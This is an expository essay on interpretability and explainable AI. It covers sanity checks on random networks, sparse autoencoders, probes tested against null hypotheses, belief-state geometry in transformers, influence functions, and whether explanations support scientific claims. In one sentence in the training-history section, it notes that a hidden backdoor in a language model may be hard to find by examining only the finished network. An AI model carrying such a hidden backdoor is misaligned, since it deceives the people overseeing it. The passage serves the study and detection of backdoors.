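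Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, organises such additions with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them. The ontology defines types of explanation and the conditions each must meet, so that software can work out which type suits a user's question. For example, a customer and a loan officer may need different explanations of the same credit decision.

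Chari also built a system for clinicians that adds context to predictions of chronic kidney disease. A risk model makes a prediction, and an explanation method identifies the important features. Language models then search diabetes guidelines for answers to questions about those features. When clinicians discussed a prototype in expert panels, one theme was the connection to medical knowledge outside the model.

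A guideline can recommend what to do about a patient's condition, which no attribution can. But it doesn't explain why the model gave its score, and showing it beside an attribution can mislead. In the critical-care example, the model predicts a higher risk for patients on a drug because doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients. If such a system then retrieves a passage about the drug's side effects, the clinician sees a convincing but wrong explanation for the score. The attribution and the passage are both accurate, but together they suggest that the drug is harming the patient.

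Jacovi and Goldberg warn about a more extreme case, in which a text generator learns to write explanations from examples written by people. Its explanations may sound right but are not guaranteed to be faithful. They consider this especially dangerous when, for example, a judge believes that the text reflects how a model predicted reoffending. The US rule for lenders would also exclude an unchecked justification, because lenders must give the factors they actually scored. A system that adds knowledge should therefore show which statements come from the model and which come from elsewhere.

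### When agreement with experts is a test

If a hospital accepts only explanations that its doctors expect, no explanation can show the doctors that they are wrong. The same problem is harder to notice when analysts try several explanation methods and keep the one whose maps look most sensible. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

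A successful check is weaker evidence if it was likely to succeed anyway. At the NIH, the odds that one of the convolutional network's flags was correct were 0.57 to 1. Among the half of the flags whose maps were most concentrated in the chest, the odds were 0.54 to 1, so passing this test was almost no evidence that a flag was correct. In Hanoi, the same selection raised the odds from 0.77 to 0.99, while selecting the half of the flags with the highest confidence raised them to 1.38.

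Agreement with experts is a test only if the developers have not already used the same knowledge to train the model or tune the explanation. They can hold some of it back for testing. If radiologists list ten kinds of marking that should not affect a diagnosis, the developers might penalise reliance on five and check the finished model against the other five. The experts should also record what they expect before they see the explanation, because once they see a region highlighted, they can easily think of a reason why it matters. The Stanford outlines meet this condition for maps that researchers computed later.

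Experts and models can also share a source of error. Doctors who have seen many treated patients die may believe that a drug is dangerous, and a model trained on those patients' records may give the drug a high score. Their agreement adds little evidence, because both reflect the same confounding. Knowledge from a randomised trial, or of how the data were produced, would be a more independent check. A technician who places tags on X-rays knows that the tags don't cause arthritis, even if the records show an association. This kind of knowledge is often more reliable than an expert's sense of which tissue should be informative.

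The right response to a mismatch depends on what the model relies on. A hospital has good reason to reject a model that relies on a technician's tag, but if the model relies on a region that radiologists merely consider uninformative, they should first find out what the region contributes.

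## Tying the internal parts of a neural network to its training

Radiologists have expectations about which part of an X-ray should matter, but nobody has such expectations about a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from its input. Researchers have several ways of reading them. A probe is a simple model, often linear, trained to predict from the activations some property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and describes each list of activations as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each latent responds to. A circuit is a small part of the network that still produces some behaviour when researchers switch off the rest.

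These methods can give convincing results that have little to do with what the network learned. A probe, for instance, is trained on its own labelled examples, so it may pick up a connection that the network never made.

### Networks that have learned nothing

One check is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this test for feature attributions on images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it could still only guess on new images. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, those maps can't be explaining how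 images relate to labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. The integrated gradients map of a bird still looked like a bird after much of the network was random, but the signs of the scores were unrelated to the original ones. Each score is proportional to the difference between the pixel's value and the baseline, typically zero. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels therefore score zero whatever the network's weights are, so the shape of the digit always shows.

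Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. For example, the gradient passes, although it can give a high score to a suppressor variable. The Grad-CAM maps that couldn't separate true alarms from false ones in chest X-rays had also passed such a test.

Whether a saliency method fails the test can depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, so it is not completely insensitive to training. However, someone who sees its map of a single bird still can't tell whether the network has learned anything.

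### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token at the input by a list of numbers called its embedding. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each Pythia language model they used, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

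| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | as trained | as trained |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | random | as trained |
| Fully randomised | random | random |
| Control | as trained | new random numbers each time a token occurs |

They trained SAEs on the activations of individual layers in each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model read texts that activated a latent and wrote a description of what the latent responds to. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the latent. Researchers often take a high average score on this task as evidence that an SAE has found meaningful features.

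In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results, so a shortage of data doesn't explain them.

In one fully randomised network, a latent responded to "Stark" in the names of a town (Starkville), a company (Stark Raving Solutions) and a film character (Tony Stark). Every occurrence of a token has the same embedding, and a random network processes it in much the same way each time, so the activations still contain some information about which token went in. The control removes this consistency, which would explain its low scores. Random weights can also preserve structure that is already in the text. If an activation vector is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero,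 then multiplying by random weights $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which leaves $z$ unchanged.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spreads across tokens, using the entropy of that distribution, which is zero for a latent that responds to only one token. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, and some latents responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The randomised networks had simpler latents that didn't become more complex in later layers. This is evidence that SAEs find learned features, as Heap and colleagues accept. They object to the average score because it hides this difference between trained and randomised networks.

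They also cite two studies in which random networks did clearly worse, one on single-layer language models and one on models trained on chess games. They suggest that language differs from chess because individual concepts appear rarely in text, which already gives it the sparse structure that SAEs look for. If so, a random baseline matters most when the input already has the structure that the analysis is meant to find.

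### Dead salmon and null hypotheses

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, and so found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability findings in random networks are a similar warning, and that researchers should treat interpretability claims as statistical estimates and test them against explicit null hypotheses.

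For a probe, the null hypothesis is that the network's training made no difference. The analyst trains the same kind of probe on $B$ randomised networks and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the probe's score on the trained network and $T_1, \ldots, T_B$ are its scores on the randomised ones. With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe.

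| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers do better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Even the embeddings do better | The final layers do better |

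BERT, a language model from 2018, may still have learned something about sentiment despite the first result. Random layers preserve information about which words a review contains, and the probe can learn from its own labels that "awful" signals a negative review. To clearly outperform random layers, BERT would have to make sentiment much easier to read than it already is from the words. BERT's advantage grew in the later layers, and a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have confirmed it.

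The third test randomised the network's layers but kept its trained embeddings. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after they had passed through the random layers. This null hypothesis therefore tests what the layers add. It doesn't show how much of the 45% comes from training, because the probe may benefit from place names that share tokens, such as "San". Randomising the embeddings too would test how much training contributes.

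Comparing a trained network with random ones also can't settle which of two explanations of it is right. The paper's example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Switching off B leaves the output unchanged, so A looks like the whole circuit, and by the same test so does B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because each has one node. But if we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas a circuit consisting only of B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both nodes. We know in advance where the two paths are in this example, but in a large network, finding an intervention that separates them can be the hardest part.

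### Predicting the structure from a known source

A random network provides only a baseline that a finding should exceed. If researchers know the data-generating process, they may be able to predict the finding itself. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made such a prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They studied small transformers trained to predict the next token from a hidden Markov model, a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move.

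One of their examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle. It has three hidden states, which we can call "zero", "one" and "random" after what comes next. Someone who knows the rule but sees only the tokens has to infer the current state. Let the row vector $\eta$ contain the probability of each state, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a source in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, the optimal belief is

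$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of seeing $x$.

Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. The source always emits a 1 from "one" but does so only half the time from "random", so it is twice as likely to have been in "one" as in "random". After emitting the 1, the source moves from "one" to "random" or from "random" to "zero", so the observer now believes that it is in "random" with probability 2/3 and in "zero" with probability 1/3. The table shows the next steps of the calculation.

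| Tokens seen | Belief in zero, one, random | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose information it needs later. But a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it might not need to store the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the claim that trained transformers represent these beliefs as a hypothesis.

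Their main test used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. It stays in the same state 90% of the time, and each state has a most likely token, which it emits 77% of the time. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the optimal beliefs for Mess3 form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the tokens alone. For every possible sequence of up to ten tokens, they calculated the optimal belief $b$ and recorded the 64 activations $a$ at the end of the network. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that bring $Wa + c$ closest to $b$, and the fitted points reproduced the fractal.

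A regression on 64 numbers might produce almost any shape. To rule this out, Shai and colleagues kept the fractal but shuffled which belief belonged to which sequence, and the regression then put every point near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression on only 20% of the data, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it. The test is severe because the shape was calculated from the source in advance and would be unlikely to match the activations if the hypothesis were false.

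Mess3 can't be used to show that the network represents more than the next token, though. A given token comes next with probability $0.114 + 0.659\,b_j$, where $b_j$ is the belief in the state that favours it, so any network that predicts the next token well must contain the beliefs in some form.

Another source, RRXOR, emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. It allows a better test because many of its 36 possible belief states have the same next-token prediction. No single layer of the network, including the final one, represented these beliefs well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the representations agreed closely with distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and much less with distances between the next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). This supports the idea that the network keeps information for later tokens and drops it by the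 final layer, where only the next token matters.

The experiments don't show that the network uses the beliefs in the way the formula describes. Testing this would require changing the activations to represent another belief and checking whether the predictions change to match. A transformer can also solve RRXOR without representing the beliefs linearly, as one person has shown by building one by hand. Later theory has looked at how a network might build the beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, as moving information within the space of beliefs.

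### Applying the prediction to language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the test to an existing language model, Qwen3.5-9B. The prompts contained only tokens from hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the optimal beliefs from the activations on held-out tokens, and did much better than probes for random or shuffled beliefs. A probe fitted to one source also worked on a similar source but not on a very different one. The activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did for every source except Mess3, where those probabilities contain the same information as the beliefs.

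These beliefs are about the source of the prompt, not the source of the training text. The result suggests that training gave the model a general ability to infer hidden states, but it doesn't connect any part of the model to a process that generated its training data.

Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text. Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model can always describe a sequence of tokens if we allow infinitely many states, so the theory still applies, but we can't calculate the beliefs and compare them with the activations. A realistic source would also have far more states than a network has activations, so the network would have to compress its beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes one form this compression could take. If a source consists of ten independent parts with three states each, a belief about every combination needs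 59,049 probabilities, but separate beliefs about the parts need only 30. Whether internet text divides into parts this neatly is a separate question.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Even without knowing the data-generating process, developers usually have the training data. They can ask how a prediction would change if a certain example had not been there. Retraining without it would give the answer but is expensive, so influence functions approximate the result. If a model has parameters $\theta$ fitted to $n$ examples, removing example $z$ changes the loss on a test case $z'$ by about

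$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that the example helped with this test case.

Suppose a hospital predicts every patient's length of stay as the average of 100 past stays, which is 10 days. One past patient stayed for 30 days, and a new patient stays for 12. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradients for these two patients are −20 and −2, and $H$ is 1. The formula predicts that removing the long stay would raise the loss for the new patient by 0.40. Recalculating the average without that stay gives a rise of 0.42.

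The formula is harder to apply to large networks. It assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss where $H$ has an inverse, and $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, so analysts need further approximations. A developer can check these approximations by removing some training examples and retraining, at least on a small network.

Even an exact measure of a training example's influence can be hard to use. If 50 training X-rays have the same hospital tag, removing any one of them may change the network very little, even though it learned a shortcut from the 50 together. Influence also doesn't show which part of an example mattered. That may be one reason participants in the dog-breed study who saw influential training images failed to notice spurious signals, even after a warning.

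### Explaining a network by its training history

Influence functions usually start from the finished network. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, language model researcher Naomi Saphra argues that we also need to look at how the network developed, because otherwise it is difficult to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis. She uses the title phrase for methods that examine only the final state.

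In one of Saphra's examples, a language model treats the words of a phrase such as "football match" as a unit. It may do this because it has learned the hierarchical structure of sentences, or only because the words often occur together. The finished model may not show which explanation is right. But she reports that language models encode local information early in training and learn longer connections more easily when they can build on short, familiar phrases. This makes the hierarchical explanation more likely for some models.

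She also describes text classifiers that fell into distinct clusters when her co-authors trained them repeatedly from different random starting points. The clusters could be different solutions to the task, or one might contain models that were learning more slowly and would eventually join the other. Examining the finished models can't show which is true, but training them for longer could.

In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra says that people who don't understand a model's origins "don't understand why anything works". This is too strong for audits, since an audit can show that a network depends on a hospital tag without considering the network's history. Her argument is stronger for explaining why the network came to depend on the tag, or for judging whether a structure inside it serves the purpose an analyst attributes to it.

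Studying a network's training history requires saved copies from different stages, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. These copies can show when a feature appeared and what appeared before it. They can't show on their own that an earlier stage was necessary for a later one, because both may result from seeing more data. To test that, researchers would have to retrain the network on changed or reordered data. The forum post *training process transparency through gradient* notes that language models first behave much like n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it, and only later show more complex linguistic patterns. It also raises the possibility of a hidden backdoor, which may be hard to find by examining only the finished network.

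### A meaning that depends on the dataset

All of these checks can succeed while the analyst is wrong about what a feature means. To interpret a neuron or latent, researchers typically collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for a common pattern. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) showed that this pattern can depend on the dataset. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs, but other datasets suggested different interpretations of the same neuron. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), Bolukbasi and colleagues, who wrote the 2021 paper, found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

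Suppose a neuron's activity increases with both the number of medical terms in a sentence and the number of negations. In hospital notes, almost every sentence has many medical terms, so the sentences that activate the neuron most stand out for their negations. In news stories, the sentences that activate it most are the medical ones. An analyst who uses only one of these collections will find a clear pattern and mislabel the neuron. Comparing the network with a random one wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the neuron may have learned this combination from the data.

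More varied text reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next token, using a collection of many smaller datasets. Each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two of these datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. Examining weaker activations can also help. In the hospital notes, sentences with medical terms but no negations would still activate the neuron more than sentences with neither, but a list of the strongest examples leaves these sentences out.

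## From a faithful account of the model to a claim about the world

Suppose an analyst has avoided all of these mistakes. Her network predicts well on new data, and her explanation correctly describes what the network computes. She now wants to report that a feature contributes to a disease, or that a molecule works by a certain mechanism. Oh and Jin argue that even perfect prediction and a perfect explanation of the network would not justify such a conclusion.

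### Why two perfect scores are not enough

Their five-step argument is about the structure of a phenomenon, by which they mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation rather than the regularities that help to predict it.

1. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes. To check this, the analyst needs only a record of predictions and outcomes.
2. To check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, she needs only the model and some inputs to run it on.
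3. Neither check uses any information about the structure of the phenomenon.
4. Two models can give the same output for every input but compute it by different routes, only one of which resembles the phenomenon. They are then equally reliable, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations.
5. The checks therefore give the same results whichever of the two models she has. If she believes that the phenomenon works the way her explanation describes, and this turns out to be true, she was lucky.

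For example, suppose the liver converts half of a dose $x$ into an active substance, and the drug's effect is the square of the amount of that substance. One model halves the dose and then squares it, while another squares the dose and then divides by four:

$$\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{x^2}{4}.$$

No record of doses and effects can distinguish these models. At a dose of 4, both predict an effect of 4, but the intermediate quantity is 2 in the first model and 16 in the second. A blood test for the active substance would show which model is right, but that is a new measurement of the patient rather than a better score on either check.

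The two models do agree about how the effect would change with the dose. If researchers assigned the doses at random, they can use either model to answer that causal question, however it computes its predictions. Oh and Jin could fairly reply that random assignment is a fact about the experiment that neither check establishes. Still, a scientist can sometimes draw causal conclusions from a reliable model without knowing the mechanism. Oh and Jin's argument also does not undermine claims about associations, which Freiesleben and colleagues designed their five-step procedure to support.

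A more practical problem is a misleading feature that predicts the target everywhere researchers can test. Oh and Jin's example is the way patients are positioned for a chest X-ray. If position correlates with disease at every available hospital, a network that uses position and one that uses the lungs would make the same predictions, and adding more such hospitals would not help. A sick patient in the position typical of healthy ones would distinguish the two networks, but there are no such patients in the data. Researchers would have to edit the disease into an image while keeping the position fixed, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both require prior knowledge of the disease or the hospital.

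A faithful explanation is useful here because it can reveal that the network relies on position. But it would show reliance on a shadow on the lungs in the same way, so a radiologist has to recognise that only the shadow could be a sign of disease.

Scientists could instead allow only models whose parts and connections match what they already know about the phenomenon. A faithful explanation of such a model would describe real structure, but Oh and Jin point out that the scientists put that structure there themselves. The same applies to a causal graph that an analyst supplies to an attribution method. The model may still work differently from the phenomenon at any finer level of detail. For instance, a network that has to compute the amount of active substance before the effect may do so in a way that has nothing to do with the liver.

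### Whether a good track record is enough

Reliabilists in philosophy hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Oh and Jin consider a reliabilist reply, based on the work of Juan Durán, that for some claims a model only needs to track the phenomenon well, not share its structure. They accept this for predictions. For example, a hospital can rely on a network with a good record to predict which patients will deteriorate overnight. But they reject it for claims about mechanisms.

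The history of scurvy, as *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) tells it, shows what a track record can leave out. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons were an effective remedy, and the British navy later gave every sailor a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century. People boiled the juice or stored it in copper to preserve it, and they replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Nothing in the remedy's earlier record showed that these changes would matter. The failures made sense only after scientists identified vitamin C.

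A reliabilist could still defend some claims about mechanisms. Suppose an explanation method has marked 60 molecular fragments as responsible for various drugs' effects, and chemists have tested them and confirmed 50. They would then have some reason to believe the method's next result before testing it. But building this record takes 60 experiments, and it involves comparing explanations with the structure of the phenomenon, which neither of the usual checks does.

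### Link uncertainty

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world with a neural network is link uncertainty, not opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

Her first example is a simple model of segregation. The economist Thomas Schelling put two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. The board ended up segregated, even though each coin would have stayed put with as few as 30% of its neighbours of its own type. We can learn from this without following each coin or knowing whether the simulation ran on a computer. But we learn only how segregation could arise. Years later, studies of real populations provided limited evidence that such preferences contribute to segregation.

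Philosophers call an account of a possible cause a how-possibly explanation, and an account of the real cause a how-actually explanation. Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque but differ in how much evidence links them to the phenomenon.

| Network | What it predicts | Evidence for the link | Link uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer | Low |
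| Deep Patient | Future diseases, from medical records | Records are relevant, but the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests | Higher |
| Face classifier | Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Many of the features reflect grooming and conventions for profile pictures | Very high |

Given five photographs of each person in a pair, one gay and one straight, the face classifier correctly identified which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation. But these hormones don't determine how people pose for a dating profile, so the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence for the theory.

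Sullivan is right that accuracy can't fill this gap, but opacity seems to matter more than she allows. Anyone who reads Schelling's rule can see which cause to look for in real cities, whereas a network's weights don't identify a cause to test. Nobody can discover that the face classifier responds to grooming without finding out which features it uses. Even the melanoma classifier may not use the features doctors know about. If doctors tend to photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, for example, the network may be detecting the ruler. Sullivan partly accepts this, since she recommends saliency maps for ruling out models that rely on obvious proxies.

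Scientists can also learn what information a network uses without understanding its inner workings. Boge and Mosig describe how particle physicists removed information about certain physical quantities from a network's data. The network's performance collapsed, so it must have depended on that information, although the experiment didn't show how the network acquired or stored it.

Strong evidence for the link between a model and the world may not be enough for an explanation either. AlphaFold2, trained on about 170,000 known protein structures, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Few networks are more closely connected to experimental data, yet Boge and Mosig doubt that its predictions alone explain why proteins fold as they do.

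Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, makes the general version of this objection. She compares machine learning models to phenomenological models, which describe regularities in the data without giving their causes. In her view, scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanism that produces these regularities, a gap she calls mechanism uncertainty.

This describes AlphaFold2 better than link uncertainty does, and the distinction affects what scientists should do next. Sullivan suggests reducing the uncertainty about Deep Patient through further statistical models, clinical trials or long-term studies. If Jensen is right, further statistical models would help least, because they can confirm a regularity without showing what produces it.

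### Useful and misleading simplifications

Most explanations of neural networks simplify them, so critics object that the explanations are false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that scientists often use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions. The ideal gas law, for instance, assumes that the particles of a gas don't interact. A more accurate equation is

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\,\frac{n^2}{V^2} + \cdots,$$

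where $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $T$ the temperature and $R$ a constant. The coefficients $B$ and $C$ reflect the interactions between particles. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. At low pressure, $n/V$ is small and the other terms hardly matter, so the law correctly shows that interactions are unimportant there. At high pressure they do matter, and physicists use a different law.

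Sullivan contrasts this with a model that the Dutch health institute built in 2021 to measure nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption.

Sullivan applies a view of idealisation on which an explanation may distort only what makes no difference. She finds that leading feature attribution and counterfactual methods often fail this test. She also separates the question of how an explanation simplifies a model from that of how the model simplifies the world.

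A simplification that is harmless in an account of the model can mislead when it is read as a claim about the world. In the critical-care example, suppose the drug is such a good indicator of how sick a patient is that the recorded severity barely changes the network's output. An explanation that omits severity then describes the network almost as well as one that includes it. But a doctor who reads it as an account of why patients die won't see that severity is the confounder that makes the drug look dangerous.

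### Evidence that turns a possibility into a finding

Oh and Jin accept that explaining a reliable model can produce how-possibly claims, but only if scientists can relate the claims to existing theory, compare them with systems whose structure they know, or test them. Buijsman is similarly cautious about new techniques for extracting structural equations from predictive networks. He considers the equations only a starting point for causal explanations, because they will often fail to account for confounders and colliders.

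Oh and Jin leave open what good corroboration would be. Boge and Mosig propose that an explanation obtained with the help of a model should lead to a prediction that its rivals contradict. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis $H$ explains new evidence $E$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \neg E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(H \mid \neg E)},$$

where all the probabilities take the existing evidence into account. The value is 1 if $H$ explains $E$ perfectly, 0 if $H$ is irrelevant to it, and −1 if $H$ would perfectly explain the absence of $E$.

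Suppose a network detects a disease from a shadow on X-rays. One hypothesis is that the disease causes the shadow, and the other is that the shadow comes from how hospitals position sick patients. Assume that the two are equally likely and that there are no other possibilities. If we test the network at another hospital with the same positioning, both hypotheses give a 90% probability that the shadow will still indicate the disease. Either result leaves them equally likely, so the measure is 0. If we instead test it in a ward where staff position every patient the same way, the first hypothesis still gives success a 90% probability, but the second gives it only 10%. Success now raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 90%, failure lowers it to 10%, and the measure is 0.8. The second test is useful because it removes the difference in positioning, which leads the hypotheses to different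 predictions. Testing more patients under the original positioning would not do this.

The amount of evidence scientists need also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that this risk raises the standard for validating a model against the world. The evidence for a hypothesis may justify a cheap laboratory test long before it justifies treating patients.

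Boge and Mosig's main example comes from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests to distinguish compounds that act on two particular proteins from those that act on only one. Shapley values showed that caffeine, as part of a larger molecule, was important for some predictions of dual action. This suggested that caffeine causes the dual action in a certain class of compounds. A literature search found a 2008 study in which caffeine derivatives, clearly distinct from the compounds in the sample, acted on two proteins.

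Boge and Mosig overstate their case when they conclude that a connection with caffeine was the only reasonable explanation left. The sample also contained a few compounds with caffeine that acted on only one protein, and the forests misclassified almost all of them. Caffeine is therefore not sufficient for dual action, even if the forests used it as a predictor. The literature search was not a severe test of the hypothesis, because finding nothing would hardly have refuted it. Boge and Mosig suggest better tests, such as altering the caffeine part of a molecule and checking whether the dual action disappears.

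### A new class of antibiotics

The class of antibiotics that Wong and colleagues reported in 2024 is supported by more laboratory evidence. The researchers measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells, then trained graph neural networks on the results to predict the activity and toxicity of about 12 million other compounds.

To explain the high scores, Wong and colleagues used a search algorithm that removes parts of a molecule to look for a small fragment that the networks still score as active. They grouped promising compounds by these fragments and tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. The active ones were concentrated in the groups that the explanations had suggested. One group worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA), which many common antibiotics can't kill, and reduced MRSA infections in mice.

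| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The networks give high scores to compounds with a certain fragment | The explanation |
| Compounds with such fragments are more often active | Tests of 283 compounds |
| Compounds from one group reduce MRSA infections in mice | Experiments on mice |
| They work by disrupting the proton gradient across bacterial membranes | Further laboratory work |

The explanation alone supports only the first claim, but it was more useful to the researchers than a ranked list of compounds. It suggested that other molecules with the same fragment would also work, a prediction that the laboratory tests could have refuted.

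The data were also unusually favourable because Wong and colleagues added each compound to the bacteria themselves, which avoided the kind of confounding that affects the critical-care drug. Fragments could still be confounded. Chemists often make compounds in families, so a highlighted fragment may usually occur together with the part of the molecule that causes the effect. To show that the fragment itself is responsible, Wong and colleagues would have to change it while keeping the rest of the molecule the same.

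The evidence for how the compounds work came from the laboratory, since a fragment of a molecule doesn't reveal the mechanism. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds selectively dissipate the proton motive force. Bacteria need this gradient across their membrane for many functions, including making the molecules that store their energy.

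*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review, calls the approach a significant advance over the "black-box" discovery of the antibiotic candidate halicin, partly because that discovery lacked a mechanistic explanation. However, halicin appears to work by a similar mechanism, according to the Broad Institute, so a team can use an unexplained network to find a compound and still work out how it kills bacteria. The explanation made the search for new classes more efficient, but it did not replace the experiments on the mechanism.

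DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied neural networks trained to detect COVID-19 in X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. To test whether the networks relied on the markers, the researchers swapped them between positive and negative images. This changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The maps correctly showed what the networks relied on, but the positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, and the networks had learned to recognise differences between those sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

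Nobody would conclude from the saliency maps that a marker causes COVID-19, but a scientist who saw the outline of the heart highlighted in them might have proposed that the infection visibly changes the heart. To test this, she would need to compare infected and uninfected patients from the same hospital, imaged in the same way.
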